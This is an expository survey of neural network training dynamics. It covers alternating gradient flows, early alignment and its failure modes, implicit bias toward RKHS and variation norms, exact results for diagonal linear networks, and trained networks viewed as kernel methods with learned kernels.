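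The loss can stay nearly flat while the neurons' directions, and with them the tangent kernel, change greatly. In *The Accuracy Well*, Gusev, Golikov and Yarotsky (2026) found that classification accuracy often rises early, drops while the loss is still nearly flat, and recovers only when the loss falls. Their explanation is that training at first adds a small amount of every part of the target to the output, which is enough to rank the classes correctly. The fastest-growing parts then dominate and distort the ranking until the others catch up. They proved this for linear networks, including a case in which accuracy approaches 100%, falls to 0 and returns to 100%. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST, the effective share of neurons contributing to the predictions was lowest near the bottom of the dip in accuracy.

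### Alternating Gradient Flows

The hand calculation treats turning, growth and fitting as separate steps. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this separation into an algorithm, AGF, for two-layer networks whose activation satisfies σ(0) = 0. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose effect on the output is negligible, and active ones, which have fitted as much of the target as they can. Each dormant neuron has a utility,

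U(θ) = average over the data of (the neuron's output with weights θ) × (target − output of the active neurons),

where θ contains both its input and output weights. The utility is high if the neuron would reduce the remaining error. Since dormant neurons don't affect this error, each evolves on its own.

For small weights, U grows like a power κ of the weights' length. For ReLU and linear neurons κ = 2, because the output is a product of two weights. If θ̄ = θ/‖θ‖ is the direction, then

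dθ̄/dt = ‖θ‖^(κ−2) · (∇U(θ̄) minus its component along θ̄) and d‖θ‖/dt = κ‖θ‖^(κ−1) · U(θ̄).

With κ = 2 and balanced layers, these reduce to the equations for a single ReLU neuron. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Mark all neurons as dormant.
2. Let each dormant neuron turn to increase its utility, and add up κU(θ̄) over time. For κ = 2, a neuron reaches length 1 when this total equals ln(1/‖θ(0)‖). The first neuron to do so becomes active.
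3. Hold the dormant neurons still and run gradient flow on the active ones until their loss stops falling. An active neuron that returns to the origin becomes dormant again.
4. Recompute the error and return to step 2, unless no dormant neurons remain or the network has reached a local minimum.

Step 2 produces a plateau and predicts its length. Step 3 produces a drop, which the algorithm treats as instantaneous, and predicts its size.

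In the two-sample example, the highest utility is ‖D‖/2, so the total grows at rate ‖D‖. Each neuron starts with ‖θ(0)‖ = 0.0014, which gives switching times of 6.6 and 13.1, each about 0.7 earlier than the halfway times of 7.3 and 13.8. As the initial weights get smaller, this gap stays the same while the plateaus get longer, so the relative error goes to zero. AGF also gives the correct loss levels of 1.25, 0.25 and 0.

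### Where the algorithm matches gradient flow

Kunin and colleagues studied diagonal linear networks, in which each neuron multiplies a single input coordinate by two trainable weights. They proved that, as the initial weights shrink to zero, AGF produces the same sequence of saddles and switching times as an algorithm by Pesme and Flammarion, which was already known to describe gradient flow. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends Pesme and Flammarion's theorem to more general two-layer diagonal networks and to deep ones.

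For fully connected linear networks, the match is a conjecture. AGF predicts that the network learns one direction at a time, and that at each stage it has the best fit possible with the number of directions learned so far. The predictions agreed well with simulations on Gaussian inputs. The analysis follows orthogonal directions instead of individual neurons, because a linear network can mix its neurons without changing its output.

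Kunin and colleagues applied this analysis to modular addition with a squared activation. The network receives two shifted copies of a template vector and must output the template shifted by the sum of the two shifts. They proved that utility is highest for neurons whose weights are cosine waves at the template's strongest frequency. After the network learns that frequency, utility is highest at the next strongest one.

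A test of this analysis used addition modulo 20, with a template containing three frequencies of strength 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula gives loss levels of 6.56, 1.56, 0.31 and 0, and training closely followed the numerical AGF prediction. The analysis assumes that a whole group of neurons becomes active at once, and its formula gives only a lower bound on the switching times.

No general proof covers ReLU networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists formal results on saddle-to-saddle dynamics for linear networks and for nonlinear two-layer networks on specific data. It describes the full course of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. Kunin and colleagues note that real loss curves often have no visible steps, and hypothesize that many small steps may blend into a smooth curve.

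### Slow escape and dead neurons

Small weights delay the start of fitting by an amount that depends on κ. For an initial length of 0.001, the accumulated utility has to reach 6.9 when κ = 2, as in ReLU networks, but 999 when κ = 3, as in the modular-addition network. As the initial length shrinks, the wait grows only logarithmically for κ = 2, but in inverse proportion to the length for κ = 3.

The time to leave the origin grows only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink. But the proofs by Boursier and colleagues need initial weights that shrink exponentially with n, so this time grows at least in proportion to n.

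Dead neurons reduce the effective width, and gradient flow doesn't normally revive them. Min and colleagues show that with well-separated data, a neuron with a positive output weight won't die if at least one positive sample activates it initially. Losing some neurons does little harm if others cover the same directions. But training can fail if alignment leaves no neuron in a direction that the network needs later.

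### When alignment stops training too early

Boursier and Flammarion's paper on early alignment gives a dataset of three points on which this happens at any width. In one example of the construction, the inputs are −0.9, 0 and 0.9 and the targets are 1, 0.1 and 1. Each input also has a second coordinate fixed at 1, which supplies the bias. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly.

The input vectors (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1) all have positive inner products with each other, and all the targets are positive. Any active neuron with a positive output weight therefore ends up active on all three points and turns toward the only extremal direction, (0, 1). The aligned neurons grow together until they reach the best linear fit, the constant 0.7, where training stops with a loss of 0.09.

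The remaining errors, target minus output, are 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A neuron with a positive output weight that was active on only one of the outer points could reduce them, but no such neuron is left. A neuron with a negative output weight subtracts its activation from the network's output. This would not lower the loss, because ReLU is convex and the neuron's average activation at the two outer points is therefore at least its activation at the middle point.

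This failure persists at infinite width, but it doesn't contradict Chizat and Bach's global convergence theorem, which relies on a smooth flow. Boursier and Flammarion show that with ReLU and finitely many samples, the flow can move every neuron out of a whole region of directions.

The failure also depends on the condition |a_j| ≥ ‖w_j‖. If some neurons start with ‖w_j‖ > |a_j|, their output weights can change sign, and the network fits these three points. In another experiment on different data, training failed even with such an initialization.

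When the targets are noisy, a network can predict better if training converges before it fits the data exactly. In their paper on simplicity bias, Boursier and Flammarion studied a linear target with noise. For restricted input distributions in d dimensions and at least order d³ log d samples, they proved that a network of any width converges to nearly the ordinary least-squares fit instead of fitting the noise. They then trained 10,000 neurons on Gaussian inputs in five dimensions, which the theorem doesn't cover. With 500 samples, the network fitted the training data exactly and predicted much worse than least squares. With more than about 3,000 samples, it no longer fitted the noise, and its test loss came close to the noise level. At 5,000 samples, 91% of the neurons had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.9 with the least-squares direction, compared with 31% at 500.

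Larger models also sometimes fail to fit all their training data. This may be because of early alignment or because finite training steps make exact fits unstable. Boursier and Flammarion leave open which is responsible.

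## Which fitted function each regime selects

When a network has more weights than it needs, many functions fit the training data exactly. Suppose a network with one input x is trained on the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). Two line segments can join these points, and so can a smooth curve, the natural cubic spline. At x = 0.5 the segments give 0.5 and the spline gives 0.69. A wide ReLU network can produce the segments exactly and approximate the spline as closely as we like. Both functions have zero training loss, so which one the network learns depends on the path that gradient flow takes from the initial weights.

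In the lazy regime, theory gives a complete answer. For networks that learn features, there are exact answers only in special cases.

### The lazy regime: the smallest change in RKHS norm

In the lazy regime, the outputs on the training inputs are linear in the weights,

f(θ) = f_0 + J(θ − θ_0),

where each row of J is the gradient of the output at one training input. Gradient flow can move the weights only along combinations of these rows. Any other weights that fit the data differ from the endpoint of the flow by a vector v with Jv = 0, which is at a right angle to every row. By Pythagoras's theorem, those other weights are further from θ_0. Gradient flow therefore ends at the nearest weights that fit the data,

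θ_∞ = θ_0 + Jᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f_0), with K = JJᵀ.

The squared distance travelled is (y − f_0)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − f_0). *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* notes that this is also the squared RKHS norm of the change in the function. The trained network is therefore the interpolating function closest to the initial one in this norm.

### Two norms for the same neurons

The RKHS norm depends on the kernel, and the simplest case is the random-feature model, in which only the output weights train. Write a function as a combination of ReLU neurons whose hidden vectors η have length one,

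f(x) = ∫ a(η) σ(η·x) dτ(η),

where τ is the uniform distribution over directions. Many choices of a can give the same f. Bach and Chizat compare two norms that differ only in how they measure a:

- The squared RKHS norm is the smallest possible value of ∫ |a(η)|² dτ(η). Functions for which it is finite form the space F₂.
- The variation norm is the smallest possible value of ∫ |a(η)| dτ(η), including limits in which a concentrates on single directions. Functions for which it is finite form the larger space F₁.

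A single neuron belongs to F₁ but not to F₂. We can approximate it by setting a to 100 on a small patch covering 1% of all directions, and to zero elsewhere. The integral of |a| is then 1, but the integral of |a|² is 100. If we shrink the patch to a point and raise a to keep the first integral at 1, the second goes to infinity. The RKHS norm is infinite for any function with fewer than about d/2 derivatives, so in high dimension F₂ contains only very smooth functions.

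The two norms correspond to different ways of keeping the weights small. Call |a_j|·‖w_j‖ the strength of neuron j. If only the output weights train and every ‖w_j‖ is 1, one neuron of strength 1 has a squared output weight of 1, while the squared output weights of a hundred neurons of strength 0.01 sum to only 0.01. Keeping the weights small therefore favors many weak neurons over one strong one. If both layers train, a neuron of strength A has a squared length a_j² + ‖w_j‖² of at least 2A, with equality when |a_j| = ‖w_j‖. The smallest possible total is then 2 for both the one strong neuron and the hundred weak ones, so using many neurons no longer makes the weights smaller.

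This argument shows which functions need the smallest weights, but not that gradient flow finds them. For the square loss, gradient flow generally need not find them.

### The max-margin theorem

For classification, a theorem does connect gradient flow to the variation norm. Let the labels y_i be +1 or −1 and the loss be the logistic loss, the average of log(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))). Once the network classifies every sample correctly, scaling up its output lowers the loss further, so the weights grow without bound and only their relative sizes can converge. The samples with the smallest values of y_i f(x_i) come to dominate the loss. The smallest of these values is the margin, and a max-margin classifier has the largest margin among functions of norm at most 1. Up to scale, it is also the function of least norm with y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every sample.

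Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved that an infinitely wide network with both layers trained converges to the max-margin classifier for the variation norm, under these conditions:

- The loss has an exponential tail, like the logistic loss. It need not be convex.
- Each neuron's output is smooth in its weights and 2-homogeneous, and for every neuron there is another with the opposite output.
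- The neurons can fit any labels on the training inputs.
- The initial neurons cover all directions.
- The distribution of directions, weighted by the neurons' squared lengths, converges during training, and so does the relative influence of each sample on the gradient.

Nobody had proved that the last condition holds in this setting. The earlier global convergence theorem doesn't establish it, because that theorem assumes that the weights themselves converge. The current theorem also gives no training time. Its smoothness condition excludes ReLU but allows squared ReLU neurons with fixed output signs. Chizat and Bach proved a version for ReLU with the population loss, using an extra regularity assumption that they consider arguably too strong.

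If only the output weights are trained, the limit is instead the max-margin classifier for the RKHS norm. This problem is convex, and Chizat and Bach proved that the margin approaches its maximum at a rate of 1/√t for suitable step sizes.

Experiments with 1,000 ReLU neurons match both predictions. On two-dimensional data, training both layers gave class boundaries made of straight segments, whereas training only the output layer gave smooth curves. On higher-dimensional data where only two coordinates affected the class, training both layers gave a lower test error than training only the output layer.

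### Splines in one dimension

When the input is one-dimensional, the two norms have a simple meaning. Each ReLU neuron changes the output's slope by s·a_j|w_j| at one point, its knot, where w_j x + b_j = 0 (b_j is the neuron's bias). The integral of |f''| therefore adds up the sizes of these slope changes, much as the variation norm does.

Williams, Trager and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Dynamics of Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, worked out what happens when the hidden weights and biases stay fixed. Apart from boundary terms, training the output weights from near zero minimizes

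∫ |f''(x)|²/ν(x) dx

among all functions that fit the data. The function ν depends on the initial distribution and is larger where the neurons place more knots, so bends are cheap there. If ν is constant over the range of the data, the result is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. This holds, for example, for data between −1 and 1 if the hidden weights and biases are independent and uniform on that interval. It doesn't hold exactly for Gaussian weights and biases, for which curvature costs more far from zero, but the fitted curve is still smooth.

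For the three points at the start of this section, the natural cubic spline has ∫ |f''|² = 6, while the two lines have an infinite value because they meet at a corner. But the lines have the smaller ∫ |f''|, which is 2 compared with 3 for the spline.

When the hidden weights train too, the knots can move. As a knot crosses a training sample, its neuron switches on or off for that sample, so the force on the knot changes abruptly. If the forces on both sides push the knot towards the sample, the knot stays there. Williams and colleagues found that a sample attracts or repels knots when its error is large and has the opposite sign to a weighted average of the errors around it. As knots collect at the samples, the function becomes a linear spline, with straight segments between data points.

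Their experiments varied the layer balance while fitting points from a sine wave. With much larger hidden weights, the network produced a smooth curve. As the output weights became larger relative to the hidden weights, clusters of knots formed at the samples. (One passage in the paper gives the balance for output-only training as ∞, but this should be −∞, as the paper has it elsewhere.)

Williams and colleagues connect feature learning to minimizing ∫ |f''| through a result by Savarese and colleagues. That result concerns training with an explicit penalty on the size of the weights, so it doesn't show that feature learning minimizes the integral without one. The integral also doesn't always determine the function. The points (0, 1), (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 1) lie on a linear spline with two bends of size 1 and also on |x − 1.5| − 0.5, which has a single bend of size 2 between the samples.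 Both functions have ∫ |f''| = 2, but at x = 1.5 the spline equals 0 and the other function equals −0.5.

### Why a lazy network can look jagged

The four-point fits by Luo and colleagues seem to show the opposite pattern, with a jagged curve under NTK scaling and a smooth one under mean-field scaling.

| Experiment | Initial weights | Layers trained | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, kernel case | uniform | output only | cubic spline |
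| Luo and colleagues, NTK scaling | Gaussian | both | jagged |
| Luo and colleagues, mean-field scaling | Gaussian | both | smooth, like a cubic spline |
| Luo and colleagues, smaller output scale | Gaussian | both | linear spline |

The results are compatible because the two lazy networks have different kernels. Training both layers adds the hidden-weight part of the tangent kernel, which here equals

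(1 + xx') · E[a²] · (the probability that a neuron is active at both x and x').

If the hidden weights are ±1 and the knots are spread evenly between −1 and 1, this probability is ½ − |x − x'|/4. As a function of x, it has a corner at x = x', which the random-feature kernel lacks. A lazy network's prediction is its initial function plus a combination of kernel functions centred on the training inputs, so with the full kernel it has corners at the data points even at infinite width. Williams and colleagues show that the norm for the added part of the kernel penalizes the first derivative instead of the second, so sharp bends increase it much less.

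This is probably the main reason for the jagged curve. The Gaussian weights alone can't cause the jaggedness, because training only the output layer from them gives a smooth limit. A finite number of randomly placed knots may have added some roughness.

The smooth curve under mean-field scaling is also consistent with the linear splines. Under this scaling, the hidden weights move by an amount comparable to their initial size, which may not be enough to gather the knots at the samples. With a smaller output scale, the weights have to move much further, and the straight segments appear. The shape of a fitted curve is therefore poor evidence of its regime, since a fixed kernel can produce corners at the data points and learned features can produce a smooth curve.

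### A network with an exact answer

Woodworth and colleagues found the selected function exactly, at every initialization scale, for a diagonal linear network,

f(x) = β·x, with β_i = u_i² − v_i².

Each neuron receives one input coordinate, and its input and output weights have equal size, so a single squared number can represent both. All the u_i and v_i start at α, so the initial output is zero.

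The gradient for u_i is proportional to u_i itself, and the same is true of v_i. The weights therefore grow or shrink exponentially, and their products u_i v_i stay at α². At the end of training

β_i = α² (e^(z_i) − e^(−z_i)),

where the vector z is a combination of the training inputs. This is precisely the condition for β to minimize

Q_α(β) = Σ_i q(β_i/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2),

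among all β that fit the data. For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so with large α the network selects the solution of least ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. For large |z|, q grows like |z| log|z|, which is close to linear. As α goes to zero, the network selects the solution of least ℓ1 norm, the sum of absolute values, which tends to set coefficients to zero.

Take one sample, x = (1, 1.1) with target 1.1. The solution of least ℓ2 norm is (0.50, 0.55), and the solution of least ℓ1 norm is (0, 1), which uses only the larger coordinate. Solving the equations gives:

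| α | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The weights for the second coordinate grow 1.1 times as fast as those for the first. Smaller initial weights have to grow for longer, so this advantage has more time to build up. Separating coordinates that are nearly equally useful therefore requires an extremely small α.

The theorems of Woodworth and colleagues show the same asymmetry. An α that grows like 1/√ε as ε shrinks is enough to come within a factor 1 + ε of the least squared ℓ2 norm. Their guarantee for the ℓ1 norm requires α to be exponentially small in d/ε. Such a small α also slows training.

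### The nearest weights are the wrong guess

In the lazy regime, gradient flow ends at the nearest weights that fit the data, but this rule does not hold in every regime. For the diagonal network in the example above with α = 0.01, the nearest weights that fit the sample give β = (0.01, 0.99), while gradient flow gives (0.32, 0.71). The two solutions agree in the limits of very large and very small α, but as α shrinks, the nearest-weights solution approaches the ℓ1 solution much sooner.

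*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* extends this observation to a broad class of networks. Suppose we add a penalty λ‖θ − θ_0‖² to the loss, train to the minimum, and let λ go to zero. In the kernel regime, this gives the same solution as gradient flow without a penalty, but in the feature-learning regime it generally doesn't. With a tiny λ, training follows the unpenalized path until it fits the data, then drifts slowly through other weights that fit equally well, because the penalty still has a gradient in those directions. Weight decay, λ‖θ‖², causes such a drift even in the kernel regime unless training starts at zero.

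The paper illustrates the drift with the model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x and one sample, x = 1 with target 1. From the starting point (1, 0), gradient flow ends at (1.27, 0.79), the vanishing penalty on distance from the start leads to (1.38, 0.72), and vanishing weight decay leads to (1, 1). All three give f(x) = x, so the drift doesn't affect predictions here, although it does in the diagonal network. From (0.1, 0.1), however, gradient flow and both penalties all lead to (1, 1). The paper's general condition for agreement is that the total displacement of the weights is a combination of the output gradients at the end of training, which is unusual when those gradients have changed during training.

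The paper corrects the mismatch by replacing straight-line distance with a penalty called "geodesic ridge". It measures squared distance along a curved surface of weights that contains the training path, and adds a term that penalizes leaving the surface without changing the training outputs. As the penalty's strength goes to zero, it selects the same solution as gradient flow. The proof assumes smooth activations, which excludes ReLU, and requires the kernel matrix to stay well away from singular near the solutions and along the path.

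Geodesic ridge takes too much computation for large networks, so the paper also proposes a penalty on the squared length of the training path, which acts much like early stopping. In tests on pretrained image and text models, strong versions of the usual penalties raised test error sharply, while a strong path-length penalty raised it only mildly. With weak penalties and early stopping, all methods performed about equally well.

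### Where no norm is known

We can't use geodesic ridge to predict which function a network will learn. Its surface consists of the weights from which gradient flow reaches the same endpoint as the actual run, so we must know that endpoint to define the penalty. The variation norm and Q_α are more informative because we can compute them for a candidate function without training a network.

For two-layer ReLU networks that learn features under the square loss, no general result of this kind is known. The max-margin theorem relies on a loss that keeps the weights growing, but under the square loss they can stop growing once the network fits the data. The diagonal network has an exact potential because each weight's growth depends only on its own coordinate of the data. A ReLU neuron's growth also depends on which samples activate it, and these can change as its input weights change direction.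 Woodworth and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the rich regime of more complex models still lacked a satisfying description.

Training can stop before the network fits the data, as in Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example, so a rule that picks the least-norm function among those that fit can't cover every case.

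## Trained networks as kernel methods with a learned kernel

A network that learns features can still make the same predictions as a kernel method, provided that the kernel comes from training and not from the random initial weights. In one sense this claim is trivial, because it holds for any function f that fits the training data. As long as the targets are not all zero, kernel regression with K(x, x') = f(x)f(x') returns f. A learned kernel is therefore informative only if it formed before the network fitted the data, or if we can describe it without already having the predictions.

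### The kernel at a stationary point

Dou and Liang (2019), in *Training Neural Networks as Learning Data-adaptive Kernels*, studied ReLU networks that start with small, balanced weights. At each time t they define the kernel

H_t(x, x') = Σ_j a_j² σ(w_j·x) σ(w_j·x'),

leaving out a constant factor. Its features are the contributions a_j σ(w_j·x) of the individual neurons, so its RKHS changes as the neurons turn and grow. They proved that if gradient flow reaches a stationary point, the final network is the best approximation to the target, in mean squared error, among all functions in the RKHS of the final kernel H_∞.

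At a stationary point, a small change in any output weight leaves the loss unchanged to first order, so the remaining error is uncorrelated with every neuron's output. This is the condition for a least-squares fit on those outputs.

The theorem holds at any width, for both the training loss and the population loss, and even at a poor local minimum. In Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example, training stops at the constant 0.7, which is the best fit that the surviving neurons allow. The final network therefore fits as well as its features allow, though those features may be poor.

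H_∞ differs from the initial kernel because it depends on the data and the target through the final weights. For example, a single ReLU neuron has infinite norm in the RKHS of infinitely many random features, but if training produces that neuron, its norm in the learned RKHS is finite. The only assumption Dou and Liang make about the target is that its mean square is finite.

Their second theorem concerns the part of the target that the network does not fit. With fixed features, this residual only has to be uncorrelated with them. In a trained network, moving the hidden weights must not improve the fit either, so applying the final tangent kernel to the residual must also give zero. For a single neuron in ten dimensions that is active on 60 of 100 samples, H_∞ puts one condition on the residual, while the tangent kernel typically puts ten.

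A third result adds weight decay of strength λ to both layers. For fixed hidden weights, minimizing the penalized loss over the output weights is a ridge regression problem, so at a stationary point the network equals the kernel ridge regression solution for the kernel given by its final hidden features. If this kernel converges as λ goes to zero, the network converges to the least-norm solution for the limiting kernel. That kernel comes from training with the penalty, which can lead to different weights than training without it, even in the limit.

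These results give little evidence about when the features formed, because the hidden layer and the fit could have developed together until the end of training.

### Silent alignment

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, described a case in which the kernel takes shape first. Suppose that from some time onwards the tangent kernel only grows, so that K_t = g(t)K_∞ for an increasing function g. The output equation is then

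df(x)/dt = −(g(t)/n) · Σ_i K_∞(x, x_i) (f(x_i) − y_i).

The factor g(t) changes the speed of training but not its path. If the output was still close to zero when this growth began, training ends at

f(x) = k_∞(x)·K_∞⁻¹y,

which is regression with the final kernel. For a two-layer network with initial weights of size r, the error in this formula is of order r². Atanasov and colleagues call the effect silent alignment, because the kernel turns towards the target while the loss hardly moves. It is the kernel's version of the early alignment of neurons.

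They derived it for a linear network with one output and whitened inputs, where the target is cβ·x and β has length 1. The kernel aligns within a time of about 1/c, however small the initial weights are. After that it is approximately

K_t(x, x') = u(t)² · (x·x' + (β·x)(β·x')),

and u² grows along an S-shaped curve from its small initial value to c. Smaller initial weights delay this growth but not the alignment, so they separate the two phases more clearly. At the end, the kernel gives the direction β twice the weight of any perpendicular direction.

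The linear case establishes the order of events, but it can't show that the learned kernel matters for predictions. Atanasov and colleagues note that regression with the kernel from any point on the training path would give the same linear function.

Their ReLU experiments are better evidence. They trained a two-layer network on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones. The kernel aligned with the labels by about t = 50, while its size and the loss began to change only around t = 300. Unlike regression with the initial kernel, regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions on test images well.

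Whitening matters because the hidden weights turn towards Σβ early in training, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, but must end up along β. If two uncorrelated inputs have variances 4 and 1 and β points along (1, 1), the weights first turn towards (4, 1), which is 31° away from β. They then have to turn towards β while the network fits the data, so the kernel changes in shape as well as size. In tests on CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel matched the ReLU network less closely as the inputs became less white, but it still matched it much better than the initial kernel did.

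Growth by a common factor is enough for this match but not necessary. In the ReLU network with two orthogonal samples, whose targets were 2 and −1, the part of the kernel for the first sample grows long before the part for the second. The trained function is 2 max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0), where x₁ and x₂ now stand for the two coordinates. At the new input (0.71, 0.71), it gives 0.71, and so does regression with the final tangent kernel. Regression with the initial kernel of an infinitely wide network gives 0.55. The final kernel matches the trained network here because neither sample's neurons respond to the other sample, so the order in which the two groups grow doesn't matter.

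### Many directions at once

With one output, a linear network has only one direction to learn. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analysed networks in which the numbers of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs grow in proportion, and so does the number of directions to learn. Their theorems, from October 2026, make these assumptions:

- The inputs are whitened, and there are fewer hidden neurons than inputs.
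- The output weights start at zero. The hidden weight vectors start in random directions at right angles to each other, each with length √(2ρ).
- The nonzero singular values of the target map (its connection strengths) have a smooth distribution that stays away from zero.

In the limit of small ρ, the network's singular directions align with those of the target at times of order one, while the loss stays at its initial value. The loss starts to fall only at times of order log(1/ρ). By time t, the network has learned the connections with strength above

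log(1/ρ)/(2t),

as far as its width allows, and none of the weaker ones. For ρ = 10⁻⁸, it learns a connection of strength 2 at t ≈ 4.6 and one of strength 0.5 at t ≈ 18.4. In a small network these events produce the familiar staircase in the loss. In the high-dimensional limit, the steps merge into a smooth decline.

How quickly the directions align depends on the width. If there are more neurons than nonzero connections, the squared misalignment shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by the weakest connection. With fewer neurons, it shrinks only like 1/t, because the network must separate connections of almost equal strength on either side of the cutoff.

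This alignment is weaker than the kernel-regression argument requires. The directions settle early, but strong connections grow before weak ones, so the relative weights in the kernel keep changing while the loss falls. The theorems also cover only the fit to the training data. Martin and colleagues' proof relies on whitening, but they expect the early alignment to occur without it because the covariance drops out of the equations when the weights are tiny.

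In *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, Nakamuta and Teramae (2026) solved a case with unequal input variances for an infinitely wide linear network with unlimited data. The kth input direction has variance proportional to k^(−α), and the squared strength of the target along it falls like k^(−β). For α = β = 1, the eigenvalues of the hidden-layer kernel initially fall like 1/k. With strong feature learning, part of this spectrum can steepen to k^(−4) before it settles at k^(−2) or k^(−1.5). In the lazy regime, the spectrum stays close to 1/k.

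### Building the kernel without training a network

If features form in a predictable way, it should be possible to construct them directly. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a rule for this. Let W be the matrix whose rows are the hidden weight vectors. WᵀW then records how strongly the layer responds to each input direction. The "neural feature ansatz" is that WᵀW is proportional to the average gradient outer product,

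G = (1/n) · Σ_i ∇_x f(x_i) ∇_x f(x_i)ᵀ,

where ∇_x is the gradient with respect to the input. G is large in directions along which small changes to the input change the prediction a lot.

For linear networks, a version of the rule follows from layer balance. If f(x) = W₂W₁x, then G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ at every input. Balanced layers satisfy W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, so G = (W₁ᵀW₁)². The feature matrix W₁ᵀW₁ is therefore the square root of G, a form that later work often uses.

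For nonlinear networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular datasets and found median correlations above 0.85 between the two matrices. They started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights, which makes a high correlation more likely. Their proofs cover only special training schemes, such as training one layer at a time from zero.

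G can also reveal what a network relies on. One network detected lipstick in photographs of faces with 91% accuracy, but its G was largest around the eyes. Replacing everyone's lips with one person's reduced accuracy by under 4 points, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.

A recursive feature machine uses the ansatz as an algorithm. It fits a kernel method, computes G from the fitted function, transforms the inputs to emphasize the directions in which G is large, and repeats.

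Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, studied the linear version. It predicts with F = AB, where B transforms the inputs and starts as the identity. Each round has two steps:

1. Choose A to minimize (1/2n) · Σ_i ‖ABx_i − y_i‖² + (λ/2)‖A‖².
2. Set F = AB and replace B with (FᵀF + εI)^(1/4).

FᵀF is the average gradient outer product of a linear predictor, and the small constant ε keeps B invertible. The corresponding kernel is x·B²x'.

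Suppose two uncorrelated inputs have variance 1, the two outputs are y₁ = x₁ and y₂ = 0.05x₂, λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001. In the first round, ridge regression divides both coefficients by 1.1, giving 0.909 and 0.045. The update changes the diagonal of B² from (1, 1) to (0.909, 0.047), so the kernel gives the first input about 20 times the weight of the second. The next fit multiplies each true coefficient by b/(b + λ), where b is the matching entry of B².

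| Coefficient | True value | Fixed kernel | After one update | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0.909 | 0.901 | 0.900 |
| x₂ | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.005 |

The learned kernel nearly removes the weak connection. The prediction of y₂ gets worse because the connection is real here, though removing it would help if it were sampling noise. In general, the limit minimizes the squared error plus λ times a smoothed sum of the singular values of F, which favours maps with few directions.

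With white inputs, the first update separates the relevant directions from the irrelevant ones, and later rounds only change their weights. Cheng and colleagues proved that, with noisy data from a low-rank linear target, errors in B do not build up even though each round reuses the same samples. B stays within order √(d/n) of its infinite-data value in every round.

### Features at convergence

The ansatz began as an observation, so it was unclear when it would fail. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, in *FACT*, derived a replacement from the condition that training has converged. With weight decay of strength λ, the gradient for W is zero when λW plus the gradient of the unpenalized loss is zero. Multiplying this equation by Wᵀ and rearranging gives their "Features at Convergence" theorem, which for the first layer reads

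WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) · Σ_i ∇_x ℓ_i x_iᵀ,

where ℓ_i is the loss on sample i. Unlike G, the right-hand side depends on the remaining errors as well as the slope of the predictor.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues compared both formulas with the weights of five-layer ReLU networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. At convergence, their formula generally correlated more strongly with the weights. They also constructed training problems in which the ansatz provably fails and its prediction is almost uncorrelated with WᵀW, while their identity still holds.

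The new formula and the ansatz produce similarly useful kernels. Across 120 tabular datasets, recursive feature machines averaged 85.2% accuracy with the new formula and 85.1% with the ansatz, compared with 83.7% for the same type of kernel without learned features. Both versions also learned addition modulo 61 perfectly. The ansatz can therefore produce good features even if it doesn't describe trained networks exactly.

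### Learning the projections

Another approach trains the kernel's parameters on an explicit objective. Follain and Bach (2025), in *Enhanced Feature Learning via Regularisation*, use functions of the form

f(x) = c + (1/m) · Σ_j g_j(w_j·x),

where each w_j has length one and each g_j is a flexible function of one variable. They penalize the average size of the g_j, where the squared size of g is the integral of g'(z)². For fixed projections w_j, this leads to a kernel method whose kernel is an average over j of

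k(w_j·x, w_j·x'), with k(a, b) = min(|a|, |b|) if a and b have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

Gradient descent trains the projections, and the g_j have an explicit solution. The model is therefore both a kernel method with a learned kernel and a two-layer network with learned activation functions. It needs only one term to represent a curved function of one projection, whereas a ReLU network needs many neurons with different biases.

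Follain and Bach proved that the expected loss exceeds its minimum by at most the smaller of √(d/n) and n^(−1/6), up to constant and logarithmic factors. The second rate doesn't depend on dimension and is smaller when d exceeds n^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million samples. The bound applies to the exact minimizer with infinitely many projections. Finding this minimizer is a non-convex problem, so the proof doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find it.

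Li and Ruan (2025), in *Gradient flow in the kernel learning problem*, apply a specially chosen gradient flow to the matrix that measures distances inside the kernel. They prove that if some inputs are Gaussian noise, independent of the others and irrelevant to the target, the weight of every noise direction decreases throughout training. The proof assumes unlimited data and doesn't show that the flow finds the best kernel.

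### Why the final kernel needs a training run

When the final kernel reproduces a trained network's predictions, its eigenvalues and eigenvectors explain which targets the network can predict from few samples. They don't explain how training produced the kernel, which in general we can't calculate before training.

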